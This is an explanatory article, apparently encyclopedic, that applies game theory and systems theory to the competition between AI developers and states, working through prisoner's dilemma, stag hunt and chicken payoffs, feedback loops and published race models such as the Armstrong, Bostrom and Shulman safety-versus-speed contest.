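# Game theory and systems theory applied to competition in AI development

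## Basic concepts of games and feedback systems

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Systems theory is broad, but the branch that modellers apply to competition studies how the parts of a system affect one another over time through feedback and delay. Researchers use both to analyse the AI race, in which firms or states compete to reach a given level of AI capability before their rivals.

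The leading competitors are a handful of firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and two states, the United States and China. Many people inside the firms want the option of slowing down but say no firm can do so alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of such firms signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support tools for slowing the whole field because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but rejects an outright pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. President Donald Trump opposes even a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

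Axios described the firms' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma" (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The term has an exact meaning, and whether it fits depends on how each firm ranks the possible outcomes.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

The players in a game are the parties who make choices. A strategy is a plan, fixed in advance, for how to respond to anything the others might do. In the simplest games, everyone moves once without seeing the others' moves, so a strategy is a single choice, such as "race" or "restrain". A payoff is the value a player places on an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about.

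In simple games, only the order of the payoffs matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of three options that someone ranks first, second and third. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. A payoff of 4 is therefore not "twice as good" as a payoff of 2. When chance is involved, such as a 10% risk of disaster, the sizes of the payoffs also matter, and the modeller needs numbers that are much harder to obtain.

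Payoffs can also reflect concern for others. Founders who care only about humanity, but trust their own lab's safety work more than anyone else's, could rank the outcomes of a race much as a profit-seeking lab would. Treating a firm or a state as one player is a simplification. Over a thousand employees signed a petition about the pace of their own employers' work, which suggests that people within at least some firms rank the outcomes differently.

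Two AI developers, A and B, can each race or hold back. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, so racing is A's dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does. B faces the same payoffs, so racing is B's dominant strategy too.

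A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing. If one player restrains while the other races, the restrained player can go from 1 to 2 by racing too, so that is not an equilibrium either. If both race, a player that backed off alone would drop from 2 to 1, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium. Both players would prefer mutual restraint, which would give them 3 each. An equilibrium is a coordination failure if all the players would prefer an outcome they could reach by acting together.

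In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor separates two suspects and offers each a deal for confessing. Whatever the other does, each is better off confessing, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player has to know only its own payoffs to reason this way, so it does not have to guess what the other is thinking.

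Reassurance is therefore useless in a true prisoner's dilemma. If A became certain that B would hold back, A would race and collect 4. A promise doesn't help either, unless breaking it carries a penalty. Changing the payoffs does work. Suppose the numbers now measure real amounts and some authority could take two points from any developer that raced. Racing alone would then yield 2, and racing together would yield 0. Restraint would become dominant, because it would yield 3 rather than 2 if the other developer held back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other raced.

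The dilemma also requires both sides to prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, and it isn't obvious that they do. At a summit in November 2026 Trump said that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his term for advanced AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A government that really ranked a race above joint restraint would face no dilemma, since racing would simply be what it wanted. (Public statements are weak evidence of a ranking, of course. They may be bargaining.)

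A zero-sum game, where whatever one side gains the other loses, cannot be a prisoner's dilemma, because no outcome is better for both sides than another. Editors at China Daily, a state-run newspaper, objected to treating the AI race as zero-sum, arguing that it makes cooperation on shared risks harder, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

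### Stag hunt and chicken

Small changes in the ranking produce quite different games. Suppose each developer prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone. The payoffs are now 4 for restraining together, 3 for racing alone, 2 for racing together and 1 for restraining alone. Racing is no longer dominant, because each developer does best by matching the other's choice. The game has two equilibria: both developers restrain, or both race, which is worse for both.

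Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The game is also called an "assurance game" or "trust dilemma", because each hunter's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in which a shared stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and waiting for a stag alone is worth nothing. If a hunter thinks the partner will turn up with probability *p*, going for the stag is worth 4*p* on average, which beats the hare only if *p* is above 75%. Two hunters who would both prefer the stag, but are each only 70% sure of the other, will both go home with hares. Neither hunter is greedy, and good evidence about the other's intentions would be enough to solve the problem.

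Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst result for both. In a game of Chicken between two AI developers, each ranks the outcomes from best to worst as racing alone (4), both showing restraint (3), showing restraint alone (2) and both racing (1). Each developer's best choice is the opposite of the other's, so the equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one of them races.

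In the game of chicken, each driver wants to go straight while the other swerves, so committing first is an advantage. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

| Game | Each player's ranking, best outcome first | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | race alone, both restrain, both race, restrain alone | both race |
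| Stag hunt | both restrain, race alone, both race, restrain alone | both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | race alone, both restrain, restrain alone, both race | one races and the other restrains |

(The stag hunt and chicken each have a further equilibrium in which the players choose at random with certain probabilities. In a stag hunt the third and second places can also trade, or tie.)

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in the order of the two best outcomes, winning alone and holding back together. The prisoner's dilemma and chicken differ only in the order of the two worst, losing and a race that everyone joins. Which game applies therefore depends largely on judgements about how much victory is worth and how dangerous racing is.

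With more than two players, each player's payoff depends on how many of the others hold back. In the many-player stag hunt, restraint is the better choice once enough others are restrained. In many-player chicken, a player does better by holding back when most of the others are racing and by racing when most are not.

### Stocks, flows and loops

Systems models use stocks and flows to describe change over time, which these tables leave out. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the rate at which something fills or drains it. The heat in a room is a stock, with a flow in from the heater and a flow out through the walls. A firm's computing capacity is also a stock, which grows as the firm buys chips and shrinks as they age.

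A thermostat links a stock, the heat in a room, to a flow, the heat coming from the heater. It turns the heater on when the room falls below the target temperature and off when the room has warmed up. Modellers call this a balancing loop, a chain of causes that counteracts the change that started it.

Delay makes a stabilizing feedback loop overshoot, and a stronger response increases the overshoot. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees might have a slow sensor that shows the temperature of ten minutes ago. The room gains 0.2 degrees a minute with the heater on and loses 0.1 degrees a minute with it off. By the time the sensor shows 20, the room has reached 22. The heater then turns off, but the sensor doesn't show 20 again until the room has cooled to 19. The temperature therefore swings between 19 and 22 indefinitely, although no part is broken and the target never changes. With a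 stronger heater that adds 0.4 degrees a minute, the room would reach 24 before the sensor showed 20.

A reinforcing loop is a chain of causes that feeds back to amplify the change that started it. Two balancing loops can form a reinforcing loop if they are connected wrongly. Suppose the wires in a house are crossed, so that the dial in each of two bedrooms controls the heater in the other. Someone who feels cold turns their dial up, which makes the other room too warm. The person in that room turns their own dial down, which makes the first room even colder. The two temperatures keep moving further apart, even though each person is responding sensibly to the temperature of their own room.

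Arms races can have this structure. Suppose two rivals each want only a 10% lead over the other and take turns building. If one has 100 weapons, the other builds up to 110, and the first then builds up to 121. After ten such steps, the larger arsenal has about 259 weapons, and neither side has a lasting lead. Lewis Fry Richardson's arms-race equations model this kind of reaction.

### Choice and structure

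A person who knew the sensor was slow would do better than the thermostat. Seeing the reading at 18 and rising, they would work out that the room was already at 20 and switch the heater off. The thermostat can't do this because it only follows a rule. This is roughly where game theory and systems theory differ.

Game theorists derive behaviour from choices. They specify the players, their options and how they rank the outcomes, then work out what each player would do while expecting the others to reason too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory illustrates this by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The first requires knowledge of the rock and the slope, while the second also requires allowing for a person who may see the kick coming. Systems modellers derive behaviour from the structure of the system. They write down how each actor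 responds to the stocks it can observe and run the model forward, often without giving the actors any foresight.

In a game model, a lab that has fallen behind asks how its rival would respond to an increase in spending, and may conclude that the increase isn't worth making. In a systems model, the same lab might follow the rule "spend more when behind", and the modeller studies how that rule affects both labs' budgets over ten years, given that new data centres take time to build.

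A feedback model can keep applying a rule long after real managers or ministers would have noticed the trouble and changed course. A game model can make its players too clever, with each knowing the others' rankings of the outcomes and never making a mistake. A one-shot matrix also leaves out how long a race lasts and what builds up during it. Game and feedback models do overlap. In evolutionary game theory, for instance, strategies spread because they have succeeded in the past, and players don't need to look ahead.

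### Origins and evidence

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern founded game theory as a mathematical subject in 1944. John Nash introduced his idea of equilibrium around 1950, and the economist Thomas Schelling applied the theory to threats, promises and nuclear bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Systems models of rivalry go back at least to Richardson, an English meteorologist who studied arms races between the world wars. Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, developed system dynamics, the computer modelling of stocks, flows and delays, from the 1950s. Donella Meadows and her colleagues made the method famous with *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study of population, industry and natural resources. In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus criticised Forrester's closely related world model for its thin data and for leaving out technical progress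 and prices, which are among the main ways people adapt to scarcity.

A proof shows what follows from the assumptions of an AI race model, and a simulation does the same when the mathematics is too hard to solve by hand. Neither shows that the assumptions describe OpenAI or the Chinese government. For evidence of that, researchers use experiments with paid volunteers, exercises in which experts play governments and firms, and the record of what firms and governments have done. Philosophers disagree about whether game theory can be tested at all, a question the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* discusses at length. On one view, game theory is mathematics, so no observation could refute it, though observations could still show that it is little help in describing people.

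In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the American military research institute RAND, had two colleagues play the game now called the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not settle into constant defection, the equivalent of always racing in AI development, although that was the equilibrium. Flood and Dresher took the result as a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games. Nash replied, in comments that Flood printed in his report, that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single round, so the result did not show that defecting in a single round would be irrational.

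## Which game is the AI race? Two-player models

Whether two AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or chicken depends on how much harm they expect racing to do, and on how much of that harm one racer could cause alone. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both pause, 2 if both race and 1 for pausing alone. The danger of the technology lowers these payoffs. If either developer races, both lose *x*, because a badly tested system could hurt everyone. If both race, each loses another *y*, perhaps because competition makes them hurry. Both *x* and *y* are expected losses, so a 10% chance of losing 20 points counts as 2.

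| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1 − *x*, 4 − *x* |
| **A races** | 4 − *x*, 1 − *x* | 2 − *x* − *y*, 2 − *x* − *y* |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 − *x* by racing, so A does better by racing only when *x* is below 1. If B races, A gets 1 − *x* by pausing and 2 − *x* − *y* by racing. The *x* cancels out because B has already exposed both of them to that loss, so A does better by racing whenever *y* is below 1. There are four cases, depending on whether *x* and *y* are each above or below 1.

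| | *y* below 1 | *y* above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ***x* below 1** | prisoner's dilemma | chicken |
| ***x* above 1** | stag hunt | pausing is dominant |

People who call AI too dangerous to race for are usually making a claim about *x*. A large *x* removes the temptation to race against someone who is pausing, but only a large *y* gives a developer reason to hold back once the other side has started, and *y* gets much less attention. Suppose each racer independently has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is then 10% with one racer and 19% with two, so *y* is nearly as large as *x*. If only the first system to arrive can cause a disaster, and developers would cut the same corners with or without a rival, a second racer adds very little risk.

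### Rewards, risks and the wait for AGI

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled two countries competing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of *A*. The other receives *B*, since it can still adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *q*, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

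If a country's rival has chosen the baseline pace, accelerating raises the country's chance of winning from 50% to 1 − *q*, a gain worth (0.5 − *q*)(*A* − *B*), at a cost of *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the cost, and in a stag hunt, which the paper calls a coordination game, if it is smaller.

For example, suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20 and *q* is 20%. The gain from accelerating, before the cost, is then 0.3 × 80, or 24. With a cost of 10, each country gets 60 if both hold back, 50 if both accelerate, 74 if it accelerates alone and 26 if it holds back alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 30, accelerating alone yields only 54, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. If the cost comes from a 10% chance of catastrophe, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the catastrophe would mean a loss of more than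 240 points, or three times the gap between winning and losing.

In this model, *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so *y* is zero. A country therefore always wants to accelerate if its rival does, however large *c* is. Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken as unrealistic for AGI, but that conclusion depends largely on the assumption that *c* is fixed. They acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the risk.

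They also built a repeated version, in which the countries choose a pace each round until AGI arrives and meanwhile earn returns from ordinary AI progress. If each country has to stick to one pace throughout, restraint can be an equilibrium even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, but only if restraint also earns more during the wait. With the numbers above and a cost of 10, accelerating brings a net gain of 14 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, shared restraint has to earn each country about 1.6 points more per round than accelerating alone would. At a 50% chance, it has to earn 14 more. It's hard to see why restraint would earn more, since a faster developer will often have better products to sell. In that case, a long wait makes racing more attractive.

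Threats of retaliation work better. Suppose both countries stay at the baseline pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Suppose also that returns before AGI arrives are the same at either pace. A country that accelerates first gets a one-round head start. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in that round, the country can expect 10% of 74 plus 90% of 50, or 52.4, less than the 60 it would get by keeping to the deal. If the chance is 50%, it can expect 62, so it accelerates.

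So the threat works while AGI is unlikely to arrive before the other side can respond. With these numbers, it fails once that chance exceeds about 42% per round. In the model, that chance is constant. If it rises as the technology advances, the threat weakens just when the stakes are highest, and countries that expect this have reason to break away sooner. The threat also requires each country to notice when the other accelerates.

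### Leaders and laggards

Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as equals, but in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give one of them a lead. In their model, each state either pauses or races to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains.

A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. *W* runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the loser gets nothing. The harm from losing control, *C*, is on the same scale, so a *C* of 5 means harm five times the value of a safe win. The other two quantities are the capability gap between the states and the technological uncertainty, which determines how closely the result follows that gap.

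A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and wins has none. But racing improves the odds of winning. At an uncertainty of 0.1, the lower of the two values plotted, it multiplies the odds by about four and a half. If two states were level and one paused, racing would raise the other's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. In an earlier survey, researchers put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. Median estimates for extinction are closer to 5%. These figures describe the overall danger of advanced AI, but the model's figure should be the extra danger of racing compared with pausing, so 15% is best treated as a placeholder.

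For two level states with a *W* of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the formulas in the paper's appendix make pausing the best reply to a pausing rival once *C* is above about 1.6, but to a racing rival only once *C* is above about 8.9. The thresholds are far apart because the second racer adds little danger. The chance of catastrophe is 12% if one state races and 15% if both do.

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". The examples in this table use the same formulas, with *W* set to 1 and uncertainty set to 0.1.

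| World | Equilibrium | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | both race | no gap, *C* = 1 |
| Trust | both pause, or both race | no gap, *C* = 5 |
| Safe Harmony | both pause | no gap, *C* = 10 |
| Subversion | the leader pauses and the laggard races | gap of 0.2, *C* = 2 |

Subversion, in which the leader pauses while the laggard races, can't occur in a model of equals. With a gap of 0.2, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If it pauses while the laggard races, it still wins 62% of the time and avoids causing a catastrophe itself, so it prefers to pause. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and at this value of *C* it judges the risk worth taking.

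Smaller prizes encourage restraint. With *W* at 0.7 and no gap, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also helps, because cutting corners gives less advantage. With *W* back at 1, doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

The paper calls the pause a moratorium, but in its equations two pausing states still develop superintelligence, and one of them wins the prize. "Pause" therefore means slow and perfectly safe development. In a moratorium where nobody builds superintelligence, both states would give up its benefits and neither would lose to the other, so the payoffs would be different.

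Which world the United States and China are in depends on how their governments see *C*. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They point to a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, with more than 30,000 signatories, to the declaration 28 countries signed at that year's Bletchley Park summit, and to the government AI safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and none of it measures how much supremacy a government would give up for safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the current Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language summary from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, Roussel's group leaves open whether the conditions for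 a moratorium hold today.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that in a race with China "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote him in *Against racing to AGI*, which disagrees with him but also summarizes the case for racing. Its supporters argue that AGI is feasible soon, that a state that controls it while its rivals don't could dominate them, that an authoritarian winner might make its rule permanent, and that some other state is already racing or probably will.

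Advocates can add that delay has its own drawbacks. AGI that did what people wanted could cure diseases and speed up economic growth. Safety researchers may learn most from the most capable systems, in which case a slowdown would delay their work too. And if AI starts to improve itself quickly, a small lead could soon become overwhelming.

Aschenbrenner also argues that racing now reduces the danger of accidents by making caution possible later. A country with a comfortable lead can use part of it for safety at the critical moment, an option it wouldn't have if it were neck and neck with its rival.

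American officials have made similar claims about the stakes. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race. The argument for racing at high risk depends on comparing a Chinese victory with an AI accident, which neither document does. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect officials to make that comparison. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

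If a rival's victory would be as bad as an accident, a country whose rival is committed to racing would have almost nothing to lose by racing too. This is a strong argument, and it holds for any estimate of *x*, because *x* cancels out once the rival has started.

Fear of defeat doesn't make racing dominant, though it is a reason to demand better assurance before pausing. Setting *x* = 2 and *y* = 0 gives a stag hunt with payoffs of 3 if both pause, 2 for racing alone, 0 if both race and −1 for pausing alone. A country should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pause. If defeat becomes eight points worse, pausing alone yields −9, and racing together yields −4, since each racer loses half the time. The country now needs to be 83% sure of its rival, but the game is still a stag hunt, because a country can't lose to a rival that has really stopped.

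This holds only if a pause stops development completely. If both countries just slow down, one of them still eventually wins, so the fear of losing matters even when both are cautious. That's why a smaller winner's advantage lowers the first threshold in Roussel and colleagues' model. The argument from defeat is therefore stronger against an agreement to slow down than against an agreement to stop, provided each side can check that the other has stopped.

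The Subversion case gives some support to Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead to slow down for safety, since a leader far enough ahead does best by pausing even while the laggard races. But in the same case the laggard takes risks to catch up, and near parity the leader has no lead to use. Rendall and colleagues also doubt the plan because they think it assumes that China would not start a preventive war while the United States pulled ahead, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm Beijing with acceptable losses. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home. And the plan depends on a government that cares enough about safety to slow down when it is winning.

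### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept much of the case for racing but argue against racing. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. Under these assumptions, they argue, a race raises the risk of starting a great-power war, losing control of the technology and undermining liberal democracy. They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

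To establish this, the argument has to show that racing *alone* is worse than shared restraint. Showing that a race would be terrible for everyone isn't enough, because mutual racing is bad for both players in a prisoner's dilemma too. The risk of war supports the argument, because a state that expects a rival to dominate it has a reason to attack the rival's data centres first, whether or not it has joined the race itself. A lone racer could also lose control of its own system, and both dangers are part of *x*.

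Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over something many policymakers regard as science fiction. But they think a government might run the risk if it could see a decisive shift in power coming, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the chance of that standoff turning into nuclear war at between one in three and even, a figure Katzke and Futerman cite in their AI Frontiers article, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*.

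The step from decisive advantage to restraint has another difficulty. The more power superintelligence confers, the more dangerous a race becomes, but the prize grows too. In Abraham and colleagues' inequality, both *c* and *A* − *B* rise, and which game results depends on which rises faster. (They leave the link between risk and reward to later work.) Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore depends on their second assumption, that states care about survival far more than supremacy. If that holds, the danger outweighs the prize, but a government that saw supremacy as the only guarantee of survival might disagree.

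In their summary of *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman add that states could verify an agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and stand apart from the rest of the economy. This seems doubtful while the companies with the most capable systems also sell them to the public.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a stag hunt in stages, starting from the payoffs that they think advocates of racing have in mind.

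| Stage of the argument | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race brings severe risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The second row reflects several routes to catastrophe, including AI that escapes control, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war and a gradual handover of power to machines. Technical safety research deals mainly with the first. Racing also makes that research harder. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use to a developer that can't stop when a system fails them. These points are good replies to the claim that safety advances only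 as fast as capability does.

On the third row, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone. An actor might need to be fifteen steps ahead, and a rival can narrow the gap by stealing the leading model or sabotaging the project. They concede that self-improving AI could still create a large lead, but think such a rapid jump would also make it more likely that nobody stayed in control.

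Only the last row produces the stag hunt. The second row remains a prisoner's dilemma, because racing together (1) still beats pausing alone (0). In the third row, racing alone ties with pausing together, so the paper's claim that racing is no longer dominant is true in the strict sense. But racing is still never worse than pausing and is better if the other side races, so a cautious government would race.

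The conclusion therefore depends entirely on raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, and part of that increase represents the benefits of successful cooperation, which is what is in doubt. A simpler change leads to the same conclusion. The table applies the risks of racing only when both sides race, but many of those risks would also threaten a lone racer. If they reduce the payoff for racing alone to 2, the game is a stag hunt even with mutual restraint worth 3.

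### Race talk and expectations

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could help cause one. This is easiest to see in a stag hunt where a country pauses if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pause, and races otherwise. Suppose Beijing puts the chance of American restraint at 60%, and then American politicians spend a year promising to win. If Beijing's estimate falls to 40%, it races even though the payoffs haven't changed, and the politicians can cite its decision as proof that they were right.

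Talk of an AI race couldn't be self-fulfilling in a true prisoner's dilemma, because each side would race whatever it heard. The game would have to be something like a stag hunt, or the talk would have to change how people see the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe the talk does change these perceptions, by persuading a rival that only racing can save it from domination. They decline to say whether a state should race against an opponent certain to race no matter what, since they consider that case unrealistic.

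The argument also assumes that the race has yet to start, at least between states. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought it had not started, because governments were putting relatively little money into frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many developers were publishing their models for anyone to use. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still find it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence. They cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that people and organisations associated with the United States have constructed and promoted nearly all of the story of this race, and note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. A secret programme would leave few public traces, so this evidence can't rule one out.

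Better expectations would not be enough to prevent a race if the two governments disagreed about the danger. Keep *y* at 0, and suppose China thinks *x* is 2 while the United States thinks it is 0.5. Racing is then the dominant strategy for the United States. China would match a pause but knows the United States won't pause, so it races too. One unconvinced government is enough to cause a race, however much each trusts the other's word. Abraham and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that both countries have the same view of the risks.

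### Is a state one player?

In all of these models, a state is a single player with one ranking of outcomes. Abraham and colleagues also assume that governments direct what their companies do. Roussel and colleagues admit that real decisions result from many smaller contests inside each country, and they cite the four-year American presidential election cycle as a reason short-term interests may win.

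A president's personal payoffs can change the game. In the stag hunt with *x* = 2 and *y* = 0, the country gets 3 from a shared pause and 2 from racing alone. A president who expects personal credit worth 1.5 points for getting there first would value racing alone at 3.5, and would therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even though the country is still in a stag hunt. Domestic politics can also have the opposite effect. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and a president who feared those voters might value racing at less than its payoff to the country.

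Treating a state as one player also makes it easy to misread the other side. After a public call in October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a pause would hand China the advantage. It pointed out that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. But Alibaba is a company, and its plan is weak evidence of how the Chinese government would respond to an American offer to stop. American behaviour is no easier to interpret, because the US government talks of winning but has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and now lets Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

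## Contest models of speed against safety

In the two-by-two games, a developer either races or pauses. Real developers can also race more or less carefully, and how careful they are may depend on how close their rivals are. Economists study such choices with contest models, in which each competitor puts in effort to raise its own chance of winning a prize. In contest models of AI, any effort a team puts into safety slows it down. These models can therefore show why a rival makes a developer hurry, which is one source of the extra loss *y* that the two-by-two games took as given.

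### The lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that many later ones extend. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so the other teams' precautions don't directly affect the danger.

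Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake, the runner-up has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must be just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up is indifferent between the two when

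*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, with a maximum of 1. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would overtake it, and if it were less safe, it would risk a disaster without any benefit.

With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If *e* is 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. A lead of 0.5 would eliminate the risk at that level of enmity. If the teams are exactly level, however, the formula gives zero safety and makes disaster certain, even if they dislike each other only slightly.

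Both teams would do better than this if both took full precautions. With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 0.5, the leader can expect 0.4 and the runner-up 0.2. With full precautions, the leader would still win, and they would get 1 and 0.5. But as in a prisoner's dilemma, temptation undermines mutual restraint, because the runner-up could then lower its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and get almost 0.8.

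### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues spread the teams' capabilities evenly between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so when *μ* is 2, the strongest possible team is ahead of the weakest by twice that amount. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *e* is 1.

| Teams | *μ* | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
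|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, and that lead shrinks as more teams join. When *μ* is 2, the average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is large. Only a team that knows it is weak will then take risks, and it can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as more teams join.

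Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the risk. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, can't tell whether skimping on safety would change the result, so it stays relatively careful. Teams that know they are closely matched skimp on safety much more. Public knowledge isn't always riskier than private knowledge, though. With two teams and both *e* and *μ* at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

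In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, because teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That seems less true now. Firms sell their models, so rivals can test them, though outsiders can't test unreleased systems. The present race probably lies between the cases of private and public knowledge.

### When the stronger team can lose

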